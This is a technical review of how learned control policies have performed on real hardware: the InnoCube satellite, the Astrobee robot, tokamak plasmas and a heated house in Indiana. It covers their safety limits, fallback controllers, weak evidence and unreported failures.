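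Full separation can also cause unnecessary braking, because a safety layer that doesn't use the neural network's lane detection may brake for an object beside the road. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety layer use the network's lane detection, which safety standards normally prohibit, and derive conditions under which the guarantee still holds. In their analysis, lane detection counts as independent of obstacle detection if neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same sensor data. Engineers still have to rule out a sensor fault that affects both.

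Some protections need no sensor. For example, a fixed limit on how quickly a valve can move works even if every thermometer is wrong, although it only slows the damage.

### When there is no safe state

A fallback controller also needs a safe state it can bring the plant to. Bansal and colleagues' proof assumes that the vehicle starts in a set of states where the safety layer can always find a safe action that keeps the vehicle in that set. A slow vehicle can usually just stop, but an aircraft or a walking robot with one foot in the air cannot.

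A fallback controller can keep a system safe without stopping it immediately. An aircraft's fallback could fly level circles, and a robot's could finish the step and then crouch. Engineers must show that the plant can reach this safe motion from every state in which the monitor might switch to the fallback. Even where stopping is possible, it can be undesirable, so Bansal and colleagues' system first sends the violated limits to the learned controller and requests a new action. It stops the vehicle only if the new action is also unsafe.

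These responses fail if the plant can leave the recoverable region before the monitor reacts, or if that region depends on an unmeasured variable. In Durkin and colleagues' reactor, one target temperature is 355 K and a runaway reaction starts at about 365 K. A fallback controller could stop the initiator feed and apply full cooling, but the initiator already in the reactor would keep reacting. Because no sensor measures the initiator's concentration, engineers would have to choose a switching temperature that is safe for the highest concentration the reactor could contain. If that temperature is below 355 K, the reactor cannot run at that target with this fallback.

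## How have these policies performed in real use?

Few learned policies have controlled real equipment for long. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning to satellites, landers and rovers. Three report a learned policy operating in orbit, and two of those describe the same flight. Nine more use a physical testbed or connect real control hardware to a simulated spacecraft. The largest group, 131 papers, relies mostly on simplified or unspecified simulations.

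There is just as little field evidence from homes. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025) knew of four earlier peer-reviewed field tests in residential buildings, which lasted 43 days in total.

### InnoCube in orbit

InnoCube, the small satellite that estimates its orientation from gyroscopes alone, has the best-documented flight. In the training simulations, Djebko and colleagues varied its moments of inertia, its orbit and its sensor errors. To make the errors realistic, they measured them on a ground copy of the electronics as it warmed up from cold in a vacuum chamber, then enlarged them by 20%.

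After launch, the InnoCube satellite turned out to be far more magnetic than expected. Earth's magnetic field twists such a satellite like a compass needle, and the reaction wheels have to spin faster and faster to hold it still. InnoCube carries electromagnets that can cancel the effect, but its magnetic dipole along one axis was 0.46 A·m², and one set of electromagnets can produce only about 0.35 A·m². Using the second set required running both control computers at once, which the team ruled out for safety reasons, so about a quarter of the disturbance on that axis remained.

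The team also tightened the operating limits after the first network had finished training:

| Limit | First network's training | First flight | Later flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed on the three axes (rpm) | 16,400 each | 1,000, 1,000, 500 | 1,500, 1,500, 700 |
| Change in wheel speed (rpm per second) | 336 | 50 | 100 |
| Rotation of the satellite (degrees per second) | none | 20 | 20 |

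Separate software, called the safety cage, switches the network off if any of the satellite's readings exceeds its limit. The satellite then drifts without commands, which is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels produce enough power even while it tumbles. Each unsupervised experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

On October 30, 2025, during a pass over the ground station, the team tried the original network with its commands clipped to the new limits. The wheels could apply only about 15% of the torque available in training. The network still brought the error on every axis below 1° in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording.

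A larger turn might have gone worse, because the network had never learned to stay below 20° per second, the rate above which the safety cage would have triggered. The team therefore trained it on the ground for another billion simulated steps, with a new reward that penalized rotation above 10° per second and abrupt changes in command. The simulator also allowed for errors of up to 25% in canceling the satellite's magnetism, just enough to cover the magnetism that remained. The new weights fit in a file of about 105 kilobytes, which the satellite could load on command. The team replaced the weights periodically and kept them fixed during each flight.

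The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025), a press release about the first maneuver, suggests that such controllers could adapt to unexpected conditions without time-consuming manual recalibration. The InnoCube mission did not test this. The team used flight data to recalibrate the gyroscopes, one of which had a bias of 0.76° per second, enough to put the orientation estimate off by 76° after 100 seconds if left uncorrected. Engineers also retrained the controller in response to new limits.

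### Against the standard controller

In December 2025, the team compared the retrained network with InnoCube's standard controller, a conventional design that responds to orientation error and rotation rate. A turn counted as successful if the measured error on every axis fell below 1° and stayed there for at least 15 seconds.

| | Learned policy | Standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn repeated | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
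| Series of different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Tolerance at which all turns succeed | 1° in both series | 1.8° and 2.0° |

The comparison favors the network because its reward was built around the 1° target, whereas engineers had tuned the standard controller by hand for a mission that needed accuracy no better than 17°. Djebko and colleagues present the standard controller as a reference for the satellite's usual behavior, not as a fair competitor. When it did settle on the repeated turn, it took 66 to 74 seconds, about as long as the network. Tuning the standard controller better might have closed much of the gap.

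The network was also slower in orbit than in simulation. Maneuvers in the repeated series took an average of 66 seconds in orbit and 34 in simulation, while those in the varied series took 87 and 50. The reaction wheels caused part of the delay. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and it sometimes stopped responding again near zero speed. The simulator included neither fault. The network had no long memory to help it diagnose these faults, but once a wheel responded, ordinary feedback was enough to finish the turn.

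Thirteen successes in a row are encouraging, but by the rule for failure-free trials they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 21%. The satellite's own gyroscopes were also the only evidence that it reached the target. In training, the team assumed a typical bias of about 0.1° per second in one gyroscope. An uncorrected bias of that size would turn the satellite 12° off target in two minutes while the measured error stayed below 1°.

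The flights tested short turns but have not yet tested the slower task of keeping the satellite controllable for days. In the original plan, the first network also commanded the electromagnets to keep the wheels from building up speed over time. That takes more than 2,000 seconds, longer than any experiment the operators allowed.

### A robot on the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm wide, that uses electric fans to fly inside the International Space Station. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) replaced its standard position and orientation control with a small network trained in simulation. The network received the robot's velocities and its distance and angle from the target, and commanded a force and a torque. The main unknown was the robot's mass, because the team could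 not tell in advance whether Astrobee would carry a payload.

Training ran in 10,000 parallel simulations. A curriculum of 22 levels began with a half-meter move in a straight line and gradually added more distant targets, rotations and changes in mass. In simulated tests with random targets, a policy trained without the curriculum succeeded less than 10% of the time, while the policy chosen for the flight succeeded about 92% of the time at normal mass. A third policy, trained on a wider range of masses, did slightly better, but the team had no time to fly it.

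The chosen policy then passed tests on a granite table, where the robot floated on air bearings, with and without a robotic arm attached. On the station, the robot had to back half a meter away from its dock. It stopped short but stayed within the permitted error of 10 cm and 20°. That tolerance is loose, since the robot could fall short by a fifth of the distance and still pass. In NASA's simulator, the standard controller moved the robot more smoothly and handled a changed mass about as well, so the flight shows that a learned policy can do the job but not that it outperforms the standard controller.

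Stewart and colleagues list redocking among the maneuvers that the policy completed. Lu and colleagues, who also draw on a companion paper about the same flight, report that the first redocking attempt triggered the robot's safe recovery procedure and that the second succeeded only after an operator started it. Stewart and colleagues do not mention the failed attempt.

An earlier project designed a learned policy to adjust the commands of a conventional controller on OPS-SAT, a small European Space Agency satellite, but never ran the policy in orbit. The team instead tested the software that passes commands and measurements back and forth, and sent preset speeds to the satellite's wheels. Lu and colleagues therefore count OPS-SAT as a test of flight software and ask researchers to state how much authority a policy had and when operators or safety systems stepped in.

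### Fusion plasmas

The most demanding real-world task so far may be controlling a tokamak, where the plasma moves within milliseconds and no sensor measures its shape directly. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural network policies in a physics simulator and ran them unchanged on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policies received raw magnetic measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. During training, the reward used the simulated plasma's true shape, which the policies could not observe.

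A conventional controller formed the plasma, then handed control to a learned policy at a set time. The learned policies held the plasma in several shapes, including an unusual one in which two separate plasmas shared the vessel for 0.2 seconds. This is strong evidence that a fixed policy with indirect measurements can control a fast, unstable plant when the simulator is good. But each experiment lasted only seconds, and engineers could end it at any time.

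Accuracy and training time remained weak points. Tracey, Michi and colleagues changed the rewards and the training procedure in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023). These changes improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. The researchers also ran the improved policies on TCV.

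In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) worked on DIII-D, a larger machine than TCV. They used records of past experiments to build a model that predicts a disruptive instability, then trained a policy on that model. On the real machine, the policy adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the predicted risk low. This is a rare case of a policy developed from recorded operation working on hardware, although the team showed it in only a few experiments. The later DIII-D policy for arbitrary sensor subsets had much larger errors on the real machine than in simulation.

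### Commercial and residential buildings

Buildings change slowly, which makes them easier to control safely but makes control policies harder to evaluate. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) reports live trials at two commercial sites, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The team first trained the policy on records of the existing controller, then retrained it as new data came in. The savings therefore came from a series of policies and do not show what the first would have saved without retraining.

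The four earlier residential tests that Mulayim and colleagues found come closer to testing a fixed policy, because three of them used policies trained in a simulator. One of these three lasted five days, with reported cost savings of 11% to 21% against a simulated baseline. The other two took place in the same Swiss demonstration building and compared the policy with measured energy use. Reported energy savings were 27% in the 5-day test and 26% to 32% in the 30-day test. These are the largest savings in the group, but a demonstration building probably has better instruments and closer supervision than an ordinary home.

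### A month in an occupied house

Mulayim and colleagues tested a learned controller and a predictive controller in a 1920s house in Indiana with a heat pump and electric backup heating. The predictive controller used a model of the house to plan the next 24 hours, and it replanned every hour. Both controllers could only change the thermostat setting, and neither could set it below 17 °C.

The learned controller first used a month of records to learn to imitate the existing controls. It then updated both its model of the house and its priorities every night, so it is not a fixed policy. The predictive controller is closer to one, because it kept the same model throughout and recalculated only the weight it gave to comfort.

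| | Ordinary thermostat | Predictive control | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable days | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Period | Winter 2022–23 | Winter 2022–23 | January–February 2025 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4% to 31%) | 20.9% (3% to 38%) |
| Energy saving, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% (7% to 15%) | 8.0% (4% to 12%) |
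| Estimated share of dissatisfied occupants | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and they overlap too much for the trial to show which controller saves more. More than half of the learned controller's saving seems to have come from keeping the house cooler. Its remaining 8% advantage over the thermostat reflects more efficient use of the equipment, such as less backup heating. The learned controller also ran two years after the others, and the temperature adjustments cannot remove every difference between two winters, such as sunshine or the occupants' habits.

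The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller. The first time, on the second day, the house had become too cold, and the controller quickly began to give comfort more weight. The other two times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that hour, so even a controller that followed their stated preference perfectly would have received those complaints. The thermostat schedule was an imperfect measure of their comfort.

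The controller's model also used the air temperature in the return duct, while the thermostat switched the heating according to its own sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often stopped the heat pump earlier than the controller had planned, so the house used less energy than predicted and the controller learned from misleading results. By the end of the month, its model incorrectly treated sunshine as cooling the house. The controller still saved energy, probably because its simple physical structure kept such errors from producing extreme commands.

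Failures of the data connection and the measurement system interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in all. Mulayim and colleagues point out that a lost command harms a fixed controller only briefly, but an online learner that records the command as carried out learns from an action that never happened. They recommend checking that the thermostat has changed before using the data. This problem is another reason to keep the weights fixed, or at least to update them only after someone has checked the data.

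Cost may be a greater obstacle than performance. The team estimates that setting up the learned controller in a new house would take about six days of engineering work, and the predictive one nine. A single day could cost more than $1,000, as much as a typical home would save on energy in several years. The team later spent only two days setting up the predictive controller for summer cooling, but its model was too inaccurate to deliver the earlier savings.

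### What the successful tests have in common

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) concludes that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on accurate simulators, and the cases above are consistent with this. The equations for how a satellite or a free-flying robot turns are well known, with only a few uncertain parameters. Tokamak physics is far more complicated, but decades of research had produced usable simulators. Even the controllers in the house used a physical model with only a few parameters.

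Other parts of each system limited what a bad command could do:

| Test | What the learned policy commanded | What limited or replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| InnoCube | Torque of three wheels | Speed and torque limits, shutdown by the safety cage |
| Astrobee | Force and torque on the robot | Automatic recovery, operators |
| TCV tokamak | Voltages of 19 coils | Conventional startup, short experiments |
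| House in Indiana | Thermostat setting, once an hour | 17 °C minimum, manufacturer's own controls |

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* similarly distinguishes between learned policies in buildings that tune an existing controller, replace it, work with predictive control, or only choose setpoints and schedules. A policy that chooses setpoints leaves the fast decisions to proven equipment, so its success is weak evidence that a policy could safely run the compressor or the valves itself.

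In all four tests, stopping the policy would also have done little harm. InnoCube can tumble for a while, Astrobee can wait for an operator, a tokamak experiment can end early, and a house stays warm for some time after its controller fails. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these policies would perform in systems where a failure leaves no time for a fallback.

The policies also had better sensor information in these tests than it may seem. Astrobee's policy received estimates of the robot's full position and motion, and only the robot's mass was hidden. InnoCube's targets were relative, so the missing star tracker did not worsen the network's results. The tokamak policies came closest to working with incomplete sensors, because they had to infer the plasma's shape from magnetic readings. None of these trials tested a policy against a slow sensor fault that it could not detect.

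### Failures that go unreported

Teams choose which policies to try on real hardware. The Astrobee robot flew with one of three policies, after another had failed about nine times out of ten in simulation. This screening is good engineering, but it means that flight results do not show how often the training method produces a usable policy. The hotel controller that retrains every night has not yet operated a real valve, so it has no real-world results to count.

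Published failures are often comparisons that make the final method look better, as with the racing drones trained without randomization and the walking robot trained without calibration. Reports of the chosen method failing are rarer and often more useful. Mulayim and colleagues had planned to use an existing learning method, but found it unworkable in the house and had to modify it heavily. They also cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, where failures often came from communication errors instead of the control algorithms. The unresponsive wheels on InnoCube and the misplaced temperature sensor in the house were also problems outside the control algorithms. A simulator that models the plant well but leaves out its connections and actuators will miss many of the problems that occur in real use.

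Selective publication can also inflate the reported benefits. In the house trial, the first estimate of the learned controller's savings had a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Suppose many teams ran equally noisy trials and the true saving was always 8%. Only about 14% of the trials would find a statistically significant saving, and their average estimate would be 22.5%. If journals published only these trials, the average published saving would be almost three times the true one. Nobody knows how strong this bias is in practice, because few unsuccessful trials are publicly documented. Registering trials before they start would show which ones went unpublished.

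Other failures develop too slowly to appear in short trials. The thermometer that drifts by 0.01 °C per day would be off by only 0.3 °C after a 30-day trial, less than the half-degree steps of the Indiana thermostat. A 15-minute satellite experiment cannot show how a policy performs after years of wheel wear. To find such failures, operators would have to keep publishing results after the demonstration ends, including every shutdown, manual intervention and change to the policy's weights.
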